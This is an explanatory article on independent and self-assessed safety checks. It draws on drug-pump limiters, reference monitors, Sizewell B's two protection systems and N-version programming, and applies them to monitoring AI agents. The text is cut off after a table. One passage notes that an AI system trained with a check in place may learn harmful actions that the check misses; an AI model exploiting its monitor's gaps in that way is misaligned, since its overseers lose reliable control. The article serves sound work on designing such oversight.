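# Independent and self-assessed checks on the decisions of AI systems

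## What independent checks and self-assessed checks are

Automated systems make decisions that can hurt people, such as how to steer a car, what dose of a drug to give, or which commands to run on someone else's computer. Engineers add checks that examine these decisions or their effects, to prevent or limit harm. A check can be part of the system that makes the decision, or it can be outside it, with its own information and its own power to intervene. Safety engineers usually prefer outside checks for anything dangerous, and developers of AI systems now face the same choice.

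In a hypothetical case, an AI system controls a pump that delivers a sedative during surgery. It reads the patient's brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, estimates how deep the sedation is and sets a flow rate, normally between 4 and 10 millilitres an hour. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers machines of roughly this type. During one operation, an electrode slips. The signal now resembles that of a patient who is waking up, and the AI system raises the rate to 40 millilitres an hour.

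The AI system outputs a confidence score with every rate, and the hospital could hold back any rate that scores under 90%. But this rate scores 97%, because the system computes the score from the same bad signal. The hospital could also run the model a second time and have it review the new rate. But the second run gets the same signal and applies the same learned rules, so it will very likely agree. Or the pump could have a limiter, a small circuit with its own flow sensor on the tube, which cuts the flow back to a preset 6 whenever it goes over 12. The limiter has no connection to the electrodes, so it cuts the flow even though an electrode has slipped.

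The confidence score and the second run are *self-assessed checks* because their verdicts come from the *checked system*, the system whose decisions need checking. The limiter is an *independent check* because its verdict doesn't depend on the checked system's information, design, execution or say-so.

Self-assessed checks are still useful. A confidence score may well drop when the signal is faint or contradictory, and a built-in self-test can find a failing memory chip that no flow sensor would reveal. In its handbook *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), the US standards agency NIST expects the most trusted parts of a system to assess their own internal state. The handbook also says that self-detection usually assumes the part doing the detecting is still sound, and that assumption failed in the pump case. For outside detection, NIST requires the outside component to be at least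 as trustworthy as the thing it checks. Designers who move a check outside therefore still have to trust something, and they hope a small circuit is easier to trust than a large model.

### Four lines of independence

Independence comes in degrees, and a check can have it on some lines and lack it on others:

- Information: does the check have its own sensors, or does it get its facts from the checked system?
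- Design: do the two work by different methods, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the other?
- Execution: do they run on separate hardware or in separate processes, so that one keeps working when the other crashes?
- Authority: can the check stop the action by itself, whatever the checked system outputs?

Suppose the pump's manufacturer saves money by leaving out the flow sensor and feeding the limiter the rate that the AI system commanded. The limiter still has its own logic, circuit and valve, and it still catches a command of 40. But if the motor runs fast and delivers 40 on a command of 8, the limiter receives the number 8 and does nothing. It is independent in design, execution and authority, but it has no independent information. (The FDA guidance raises this kind of fault and suggests that some devices monitor the part that physically delivers the therapy.) A limiter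 with an excellent flow sensor also fails if its only output is a warning that the AI software can dismiss, because it then lacks authority.

Regulators sometimes deliberately require only partial independence. The US rule on backup equipment for pressurized water reactors, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires the equipment to differ from the main shutdown system "from sensor output to final actuation device". Because this requirement starts at the sensor's output, the two systems may share a sensor.

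This kind of sharing matters because one fault can then defeat both the checked system and its check, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse a complex working system with a simple monitor beside it. They expect the two to share some mechanisms, such as sensors, even when their purposes and designs differ. Their bound on how often the pair fails therefore has a separate term for failures of the shared parts, which is not reduced for having two systems. Two systems can also fail together without sharing a part, since programmers who work separately can make the same mistake.

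*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) makes two of these lines into requirements for AI agents, which are language models that take actions through software tools in a loop. The verdict has to come from a component other than the one that produced the work, and a controller has to enforce it so that the model can't treat it as advice. The definition of a separate component is fairly broad and includes a fresh call to the same model with restricted input, although Afoud and Wu prefer a different model. Of the four lines, a fresh call adds some independence in execution and perhaps in information, but none in design, because the network that made the error also judges it.

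### Gates, monitors and reviews

Checks also differ in when they act. A *gate* is a check that an action must pass before it takes effect. On the pump, a gate would hold each new rate command until it had compared the rate with the ceiling. A *monitor* is an independent check that watches a running system and raises an alarm or takes over. The limiter on the tube is a monitor, and a little excess sedative gets through before it responds. A *review* examines the record afterward. If a pharmacist reads the pump's log every evening, the review comes too late to help that day's patient, but it may lead to a repair before the pump is used the next day. The FDA recommends logs detailed enough for such a review, including every change of mode and the number of times clinicians stepped in.

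A gate on commands can't catch a motor that runs faster than it was told to, because the command itself was fine. A monitor can, but it needs time to act between the first sign of trouble and the harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise by separating the states that break no rule at the moment from the smaller set of states in which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in the first set but not the second, because it hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. Sedatives pose a similar problem, since a dose already in the blood keeps acting after the pump stops, so a limit on the present flow rate is a weak rule. The FDA guidance suggests that designers also consider a limit on the total delivered, including the part to which the body has not yet responded.

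Run time assurance, the subject of the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, combines a gate with a monitor. A safety filter takes in the state of the system and the action the main controller commands. It passes a safe action through unaltered and replaces an unsafe one with a safe action as close to the original as it can find. The filter works the same way whether the main controller is a human pilot, a textbook algorithm or a neural network. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the filter again each time someone updates the controller, and verification gets no harder as the controller grows more complex.

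The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the physical system and no longer holds if the real system differs enough from that model. Hobbs and colleagues also warn against using a filter as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

A gate can apply a fixed rule or ask a model a question. Fixed rules take almost no compute and give the same answer every time. But as Afoud and Wu point out, a repeatable answer can still be wrong, and a fixed rule passes any error it doesn't cover.

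### The reference monitor

The classic requirements for a gatekeeper come from computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including people who could write and run their own programs on it. The danger was a malicious user who was already inside. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported a panel's answer, the *reference monitor*: a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device with a list of what that user may do. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson traces the idea to work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

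1. It is always invoked. If some group of programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
2. Nobody can tamper with it. A check that an attacker can alter offers no security at all.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, or that the system really does invoke it every time.

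Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial computer, the Honeywell 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. However, a program had to call the operating system to read input or write output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the reference monitor, it and its supporting software run to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely. The system was not tamperproof either, since several teams had already broken into it.

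The limits of testing by hired attackers also explain why the mechanism must be small. Anderson noted that these attackers had succeeded in every known attempt on the systems of the time, but he doubted the value of their attacks as a test. A failed attack would have shown only that the system's security was unknown. Confidence has to come from an analysis that covers every case, which is possible only for a small mechanism.

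The requirements carry over to safety fairly directly. NIST extends them to any function that enforces a constraint on a system, and its glossary entry for *general reference monitor concept* cites a work on system safety alongside Anderson's study. Although a drug pump has no malicious user, its limiter is open to tampering if a software update for the AI system can also change the limiter's ceiling. An AI agent that can edit files on the machine where its own gate runs is even closer to the situation that worried the Air Force.

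Even a perfect reference monitor depends on things it doesn't cover. Anderson assumed that the computer identifies its users correctly, that guards and locks protect the equipment, and that the hardware works. The pump's limiter depends on similar assumptions. If a nurse hangs a bag of sedative at double strength, a flow of 10 delivers as much drug as a flow of 20 normally would, and even a flawless limiter allows it. Engineers usually distinguish verification from validation. As Hobbs and colleagues put it, verification answers whether engineers built the system right, and validation whether they built the right system. Complete analysis can verify that the limiter enforces a ceiling of 12, but the limiter's small size doesn't help much in validating that 12 is the right ceiling.

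### Four outcomes

A check may or may not act, whether or not the situation is dangerous. In engineering, a *demand* is an occasion when a safety system has to act.

| | The check acts | The check does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The situation is dangerous | Hazard averted, if the action comes in time. The limiter cuts a flow of 40. | *Missed hazard* (failure of omission). A frail patient can't tolerate 9, and the limiter allows it. |
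| The situation is harmless | *Needless intervention* (failure of commission). A large patient needs 15 for two minutes, and the limiter cuts it to 6. | Correct inaction. The flow is 8 and the patient is fine. |

*Coverage* is the share of dangerous situations that the check catches and averts. An alarm that sounds too late adds nothing to it.

A lower ceiling on the pump would raise coverage but also cause more needless interventions. How bad that trade-off is depends a lot on how rare dangerous changes are. Suppose one rate change in 10,000 is dangerous, and the limiter prevents 90% of the dangerous changes but trips needlessly on one harmless change in 1,000. Over a million changes, it prevents 90 dangerous ones, misses 10, and intervenes needlessly about 1,000 times, or roughly 11 times for every dangerous change it prevents. Staff who deal with that many needless interventions will be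 tempted to switch the limiter off.

A check also adds the risk of needless interventions. In the monitored systems that Littlewood and Rushby analyse, only the monitor can raise an alarm, so a false alarm is a failure the system could not have without the monitor. They conclude that the more harm a false alarm does, the stronger the evidence for the monitor has to be. An occasional false alarm is tolerable if the pump's limiter only calls a nurse, but if the limiter cuts the sedation of a patient on the operating table, the designers need much better evidence that it won't do so by mistake.

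The harm a check can cause also depends on what it does when it acts. A *safe state* is a condition in which the system does no harm, such as a shut-down reactor or a stopped car. Some systems have no obvious safe state. Stopping the sedative could wake the patient during the operation, so the invented limiter falls back to a flow of 6 instead. The FDA gives a similar example of a device that, when it loses its sensor, alerts the user and continues at a predetermined dose. Littlewood and Rushby describe a monitor as turning a malfunction into a loss of function, and that loss can also be dangerous unless something else compensates for it.

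The frail patient in the table illustrates a problem that better engineering of the limiter can't fix. The limiter tests whether the flow exceeds 12, but the real danger is too much sedative for this particular patient. The measurable condition that stands in for the real danger is called the *monitored property*. A stand-in can be inaccurate when accuracy matters most. A machine that controls a newborn's oxygen supply may have to use a clip-on pulse oximeter instead of continuous blood tests, and the FDA notes that these oximeters can lose accuracy at low oxygen levels. The checked system can also stop a stand-in from indicating danger. If an automatic device holds a vital sign steady by changing the therapy, the bedside alarm on that vital sign stays silent while the patient gets worse. Littlewood and Rushby see little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor when the property it tests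 is a bad indicator of the event that matters.

Independence can also describe people, such as an outside assessor who certifies that a pump meets a standard before any hospital buys it. Here the term describes a check that runs inside the pump. A pump certified by an independent assessor may still contain no independent check.

For the running system, the practical questions are when moving a check outside makes the system safer and when the outside rule itself fails. Evidence on both comes from a nuclear reactor, several aircraft, self-driving cars and AI agents.

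## The Sizewell B reactor: a simple second system behind a complex one

Sizewell B is a pressurized water reactor on the Suffolk coast of England. It has two automatic protection systems, each able to shut the reactor down by itself if, for example, a coolant pipe breaks. The primary system runs on computers. The secondary system is hard-wired, with its logic built into its circuits, so it needs no software. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official British study group, also reports that operators can't override a shutdown for the first 30 minutes, which gives them time to work out what is happening.

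The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, plus about as much configuration data. The study group puts a modern novel at about 10,000 lines. The system has more code than it needs to shut down a reactor because it also tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts, which keeps it available more of the time. Its designers also made it configurable so that they could reuse it in later plants, which added more code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that a program this large contained no mistakes, so the target for the primary system was no more than 1 failure in 1,000 demands. The target for the hard-wired system was 1 in 10,000.

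*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives the target for the two systems together as 10⁻⁷, or one failure in ten million demands. This is the product of their separate targets. Multiplying them is valid only if a failure of one system doesn't make a failure of the other more likely, and ONR says that justifying the combined figure was a major issue during design and construction. The justification relied on the claim that the secondary system was simple hardware. In 1991 a minister told Parliament, in an answer printed in Hansard's *Sizewell B*, that inspectors would not let the software operate until the power company had made an acceptable safety case, meaning the full argument and evidence that a system is safe enough.

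### What built-in self-tests catch

The primary system's tests of its own hardware are self-assessed checks, and there is good evidence that such tests catch hardware faults. Canada's CANDU reactors were among the first to let programmable computers decide when to shut down, in the early 1980s. By 1991 the computers had run for a combined 288 years. Littlewood and colleagues report that every computer failure in that time was safe, meaning that it made a needless shutdown more likely but didn't make a missed one more likely. None of these failures actually caused a needless shutdown. In the conventional parts of the same systems, about one failure in four was potentially unsafe. Much of the computers' record was credited to self-checks of processors and memory, continuous testing, and watchdogs, which are devices that force a safety action when a program stops showing signs of correct operation.

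A hardware self-test compares the machine with its design. It finds a memory cell that no longer stores what it should, or a processor that adds wrongly, but it can't find a mistake in the design itself. Butler and Finelli (1991) point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that software doesn't wear out or break, and that its faults are there from the first day.

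Suppose a specification puts the shutdown temperature at 430 degrees where the engineers meant 340. The primary system at Sizewell B has four redundant channels, all running identical copies of the software. At 400 degrees, none of the four would signal a shutdown, even with the memory intact, the processors calculating correctly and every self-test passing.

ONR allows only limited credit for software that looks for hardware faults, and it tells inspectors to reject any claim that such software finds 100% of them. If a failure shows no signs, assessors have to assume it is present until the next test that would find it. ONR also wants designers to weigh the benefit of automatic tests against the complexity they add, since self-test code can contain mistakes too.

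### The case for a separate, simple system

The engineering argument for a second system has four premises:

1. Nobody can show that a complex system is free of faults.
2. Testing supports only modest claims about how rarely it fails, down to about 1 in 10,000 demands.
3. Engineers can analyse a very simple system completely.
4. Any faults left in the simple system should be unrelated to the failures of the complex one.

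Finding every fault in complex software is hard because the software can receive so many different inputs. The study group imagines a program that reads 50 sensors, each with 100 possible values. Trying all 100⁵⁰ possible inputs at one test per second would take about 10⁹² years. Engineers also can't safely assume that an untested input will work because similar ones did. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes will normally hold 9, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on a slightly different one.

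Mathematical proof is a way around this, because one proof can cover every input, and by 1998 it was becoming feasible for fairly large programs. But a proof only shows that a program matches its specification. In the experience of Littlewood and colleagues, a high proportion of serious design faults come from misunderstandings about what the system is supposed to do. Those misunderstandings go into the specification, so a program proved to match it will have the resulting faults. I therefore expect better proof tools to weaken this premise without removing it, at least while the specification of a complex system is long and complex.

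Testing is limited in a different way, by the time it takes. If a system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, its chance of surviving n random demands is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 1% at about 4,600 demands. So 4,600 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A claim of 1 in 10,000 takes 46,000 tests. At Sizewell B each test took about five minutes, so 46,000 tests would occupy one test rig for 160 days, and the 46 million needed for a claim of 10⁻⁷ would occupy it for more than 430 years. The problem is worse for aircraft makers. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, Butler and Finelli calculate that the first failure would take 114 years to appear on average, even with 10,000 copies on test.

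Using a thousand rigs would cut the 430 years to about five months, but the tests would still have to present each kind of emergency as often as it occurs in real life, and someone would have to judge every result correctly. If the simulator leaves out a kind of emergency that makes up one demand in a million, and the software fails on it, the true failure rate is at least ten times the target of 10⁻⁷ even though all 46 million tests pass.

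Some software has a far better record in use than tests could have shown in advance. The study group mentions aircraft software that ran for years in hundreds of aircraft without failing. But regulators need evidence before they license a system, and a record like this is only available afterwards.

Even if engineers can analyse a simple system completely, as the third premise holds, their analysis can't show that the specification is right. The ceiling on the drug pump has the same problem. The 1998 report, from a group that Littlewood chaired, says that claims of complete perfection are unsustainable even for programs of relatively modest complexity. It makes a partial exception for extremely simple back-up systems, where one could have some confidence that certain classes of design fault are absent. Hard-wiring alone isn't enough to justify that confidence, because modern chips are complex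 enough to contain design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby later found a way to use this partial confidence. Their method uses the probability that the simple system is imperfect, so a regulator doesn't have to accept that it is perfect.

The weakest part of the argument is the hope that the two systems' faults will be unrelated. Two systems built by separate teams may both fail on the harder demands, an effect that the experiments in the next section measured. Testing can't rule out such joint failures at the low rates that matter. Butler and Finelli argue that showing two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs takes about as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely.

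ONR still treats the independence of two complex computer systems as an open question. It expects a simple hardware-based secondary system where the target is stricter than 10⁻⁴ and a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material. It may, however, accept two different computer systems after a special case-by-case analysis. When it assessed a newer reactor design, ONR again concluded that a hardware-based secondary system provided adequate diversity.

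### Why the probabilities multiply

Littlewood's involvement in assessing Sizewell B in the early 1990s prompted the work behind the bound. If A is the complex system and B the simple one, pA is the chance that A fails on a random demand. B is *imperfect* if it would fail on at least one possible demand, and pB is the chance that B is imperfect. Only failures that matter for safety count, so a mislabelled warning light doesn't make B imperfect. For simplicity, Littlewood and Rushby leave out failures caused by broken components, which engineers understand better than design faults.

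The derivation takes five steps:

1. When a demand arrives, A either works or fails, and B is either perfect or imperfect. That makes four combinations.
2. If A works, A shuts the reactor down. If A fails and B is perfect, B shuts it down. That makes three of the four combinations safe.
3. In the remaining combination, A fails and B is imperfect. B may still work, because an imperfect system might fail only on one very rare demand. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
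4. That chance equals pB times the chance that A fails given that B is imperfect.
5. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design. It gives no information about whether A will fail on the demand that has just arrived, so the chance in step 4 that A fails is still pA.

The result is:

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

The fifth step would not work if "B fails" replaced "B is imperfect". Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely kinds of demand, and A and B both fail on the same one only. Each system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and so does the pair, because B fails exactly when A does. Multiplying the two failure rates would wrongly give one in a million. The correct formula for two fallible systems adds a covariance term, which is very hard to estimate.

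The bound is correct for the same example. This B has a fault, so it is certainly imperfect. That makes pB 1 and the bound 1 in 1,000. If B's developers produce such a faulty system only once in 100 attempts and a perfect one otherwise, then pB is 1 in 100 and the bound is 1 in 100,000 before anyone knows which kind they have built.

*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the independence with two urns of coloured balls. The first urn holds every demand that could occur, with black balls for those on which A fails. The second holds every program that B's developers might have written, with black balls for the flawed ones. Each demand is a draw from the first urn, building B is a draw from the second, and neither draw affects the other.

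This multiplication is simple, but it uses pB, which is a much stricter measure than a failure rate. If B fails a single test during its final assessment, it is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers then have to replace it. In the worst case that Zhao and colleagues examine, even passing an infinite number of tests doesn't raise confidence that B is perfect, because a B with a tiny failure rate would probably have passed them too. Most of the evidence for a low pB therefore has to come from analysis of the design.

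Zhao and colleagues propose to replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability below some very small threshold. For a protection system that faces two demands a year for 50 years, a threshold of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. Tests can support a claim of quasi-perfection more easily than one of perfection. But all or nearly all of the threshold is added to the bound, so with a threshold of 10⁻⁴ the bound couldn't fall much below 10⁻⁴. The pair at Sizewell B would need a threshold about a thousand times smaller.

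The bound covers only missed hazards. Littlewood and Rushby count needless shutdowns separately.

### Common causes and claim limits

So far pA and pB have been known numbers, but assessors only have beliefs about them, and their beliefs about one can depend on their beliefs about the other. If testers see A fail because its designers misread a requirement, they will reasonably wonder whether B's designers misread it too. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for this dependence is the possibility of a common-cause failure.

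They put all of these worries into one number, C, the probability that a common cause exists. If one exists, they assume that A fails on every demand and B never helps. The bound becomes C + (1 − C) × pA × pB. Since C is small, the simpler and slightly larger C + pA × pB is a good replacement.

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, pA is 10⁻³ and pB is 10⁻²:

10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 2 × 10⁻⁵

That is one failure in 50,000 demands, from a complex system that fails on up to 1 in 1,000 and a simple one with a 1% chance of containing a fault. The authors chose 1% as a very cautious value and consider values down to 10⁻⁴ credible. But further improvements to either system don't buy much:

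| pA | pB | pA × pB | Bound when C is 10⁻⁵ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1.001 × 10⁻⁵ |

Making B a hundred times more trustworthy only halves the bound, and then making A ten times more reliable changes almost nothing. At that point the money is better spent on checking the shared requirements. Assessors saw something similar inside each of the Sizewell B systems. *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* (Daly and Orme, 1992) reports that the reliability assessors could claim depended on the rates they assigned to common-mode failures, in which redundant parts fail together, and not on random breakdowns.

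The value of 10⁻⁵ for C comes from regulatory practice. A *claim limit* is the lowest failure probability that assessors will accept, however good the evidence looks, because some doubt about requirements and shared causes of failure always remains. The British nuclear industry has used a limit of 10⁻⁵ for systems made of identical redundant parts. ONR sets the limit at 10⁻⁴ for a single computer-based safety system, and without a robust justification it credits such a system with working little more than 7 times out of 10. ONR also warns inspectors about safety arguments that combine several weak computer systems. The combined claim for all of those systems in any one sequence of faults should be no better than about 1 failure in 10.

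With C at 10⁻⁵, the bound can't support a claim of 10⁻⁷ for Sizewell B's two systems, however good they are. Littlewood and Rushby think a C of 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for two systems that share almost nothing. If the secondary system's 10⁻⁴ is also read as a probability of imperfection, the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁷, close to the original target. So the case for 10⁻⁷ depends heavily on confidence that the two systems have no common cause of failure, and testing either system alone provides little evidence of that.

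Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the dominance of C could be a warning against any claim of extreme reliability that depends on common causes being very rare. Alternatively, they say, their method may be too crude, because C has to cover both real common causes and mere connections between an assessor's beliefs.

A later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo avoids C. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that pB is below 10⁻⁴. The chance that at least one claim is wrong is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, however the two doubts are connected. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10⁸ (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴). But the method gives no limit on how often the system fails if either claim is wrong, and up to 15% is a lot of doubt for a reactor.

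### What the bound requires of a check on an AI system

The derivation doesn't depend on how A works, so A could be an AI system. The 1998 study group advised against neural networks in the most critical roles, partly because their reliability changes as they learn. But a mediocre A may be tolerable if B is good enough. If an AI system fails on 1 demand in 100 and pB is 10⁻³, their product is 10⁻⁵. For systems that work continuously, such as an autopilot, Littlewood and Rushby replace pA with a failure rate per hour, and the multiplication works the same way.

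The independence step, which assumes that a flaw in B doesn't make A more likely to fail, needs more care with AI. The assumption is reasonable for reactor software, which doesn't adapt to the circuit beside it. But if developers train an AI system with B switched on and reward it for results, the training may favour harmful actions that B lets through. The AI system would then fail more often because B is imperfect, and a pA measured without B would be too low.

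B has to be simple enough that someone can justify a pB well below 1. A second large model that reviews the first one's actions can't meet that standard. It may catch many errors, but it almost certainly makes a mistake on some input, so its pB is practically 1 and the bound is no better than pA. Developers can still use such a reviewer, but they have to measure how often the two models fail together.

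B also needs a safety property that someone can write down, because "perfect" is meaningless without a statement of what must never happen. "Shut down if the pressure leaves this range" and "no command may delete a file outside this folder" both qualify. "Do nothing that the user would regret" does not, because no simple mechanism can test it. Even a written property only approximates the real danger. Littlewood and Rushby treat the quality of that approximation as a reliability, separate from pB. If the folder rule covers 99 of every 100 harmful deletions, a perfect B still allows the other one.

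## Twenty-seven programs written separately: why independent work can fail together

The bound for Sizewell B needs a second system so simple that it may well be perfect. When both systems are complex, safety depends on how often they fail on the same demand. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program to one specification, all the versions run on every input, and the majority's answer counts. Supporters hoped that versions written this way would almost never fail on the same input. If three versions fail independently, each on 1 input in 1,000, two or more fail together on only about 3 inputs in a million.

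### The experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 radar echoes, tested 15 conditions (such as whether a set of echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius), and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

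The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different set for each program so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them.

They ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values was wrong. They estimated that a million unusual radar events correspond to about 20 years of operation.

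Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed.

Some joint failures would happen by chance. The expected number follows from the failure rates of the 27 programs, p₁ to p₂₇:

1. If the programs fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given test is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇). With the published failure counts, this comes to 0.981165.
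2. The chance that exactly one fails is the sum, over all 27, of the chance that this program fails and the other 26 work. It comes to 0.018708.
3. The remainder, 1 − 0.981165 − 0.018708 = 0.000127, is the chance that two or more fail.

Over a million tests, that would be about 127 joint failures, but the real programs had ten times as many. *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a post about the experiment on the blog The Shape of Code, also gives the figure of 127.

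Some pairs were much worse than that. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. By chance, both would have failed on about 0.3 of the same tests, but program 20 failed on all 323 that program 8 failed on. A shared teacher can't explain such results, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

One of the shared mistakes involved three points on a straight line. A program can check whether the points are in line by measuring the angle at one of them. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer tested for one of these angles and forgot the other. The mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program failed all 37 of those tests too. Knight and Leveson blame a poor understanding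 of geometry, because the specification was clear about this.

Programs can also share a mistake without often failing together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong result when the computer works with limited precision. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same test only eight times. Conversely, Knight and Leveson say in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in completely different parts of the programs. Counting identical mistakes is therefore a poor way to predict joint failures.

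### Why separate authors fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why this should happen. They imagine all the programmers who might have taken the job. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of them whose program fails on x, so θ measures how difficult the input is. Two separate programmers are two random draws from this population, and on a given input their programs both fail with probability θ(x)². The overall rate is the average of this over all inputs:

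P(both fail) = average of θ² = p² + Var(θ)

Here p is the average failure rate of a single program, and Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so we should expect even two programs written separately to fail together at a rate higher than p². If program A fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so program B is more likely to fail on it too.

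Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input then has one difficulty for method A and another for method B:

P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the covariance determines how a diverse system in this model compares with one whose versions fail independently, and the diverse system no longer has to be less reliable.

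Suppose three points lie on a line in 1 input out of 100, 10% of programmers mishandle this case, and nobody makes any other mistake. A single program then fails on 1 input in 1,000 on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 1 input in a million. But whenever the points lie on a line, both programs fail with probability 10% × 10% = 1%, so they fail together on 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

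Now suppose program B's author uses a different method, which also has a 10% chance of failing on 1 input in 100. B fails exactly as often as before, but the joint failure rate depends on which inputs are hard for it:

| Inputs that are hard for B | Both fail, per million inputs | Covariance, per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same as for A | 100 | +99 |
| Unrelated to those for A | 1 | 0 |
| Never the same as for A | 0 | −1 |

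Negative correlations do occur in real software. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes pairs of faults in reactor protection programs that never made both programs fail together. One program could err only by giving a 1 and the other only by giving a 0, so at least one was always right.

In the model, adding more authors doesn't always help, because voting makes failure more likely on inputs that most programmers get wrong. If each of three programs fails on an input with probability θ, a majority vote fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. Voting therefore lowers the failure rate from 10% to 2.8% on an input that 10% of programmers get wrong, but raises it from 60% to about 65% on an input that 60% get wrong.

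### The dispute, and how much diversity helps

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the 1986 experiment. They called its programming process casual and its 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. They also pointed out that the task was small, with a 6-page specification, compared with 64 pages in one of their own experiments. They said similar errors were rare when development followed stricter rules.

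Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on only 7 tests in 10,000 on average, less often than the programs in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates. The 200 tests came on top of the students' own testing. The critics' longer specification prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less room to differ. One programmer with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that caused his or her program to fail on some of the same tests as the program of a student with no professional experience.

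Their best point is that the critics had counted matching faults but had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance predicts. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, did run this test on 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The reply makes a convincing case that engineers can't assume independence, but it is less clear that a factor of ten is typical. Bishop thinks the launch task could be something of a worst case because it contains many OR operations. An error in one input to an OR has no effect on the output while any other input is true. The test data determine when all the other inputs are false, so hidden errors tend to appear in several programs at once.

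Voting also helped in the 1986 experiment, even though the failures weren't independent. Groups of three programs failed on about 0.4 tests in 10,000, about 18 times less often than single programs. If the failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.01 in 10,000. For the NASA programs, the figures in the reply work out to a 30-fold improvement, but Bishop reports a statistically unbiased estimate of only a 4-fold improvement. A later flight-control experiment with better programs achieved about 13-fold. A buyer of three versions can therefore expect some improvement, but can't calculate how much from the failure rates of the individual programs.

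Experience in the field is encouraging but hard to interpret. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) knew of no catastrophic failure from software design faults in the aircraft and railway systems that use diverse software. But nobody knows how those systems would have done with a single good program. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements.

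### The same task for AI programmers

AI coding agents make it cheap to produce many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 language models. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 acceptance tests. The million-test campaign then went as follows:

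| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs in the campaign | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected by chance | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

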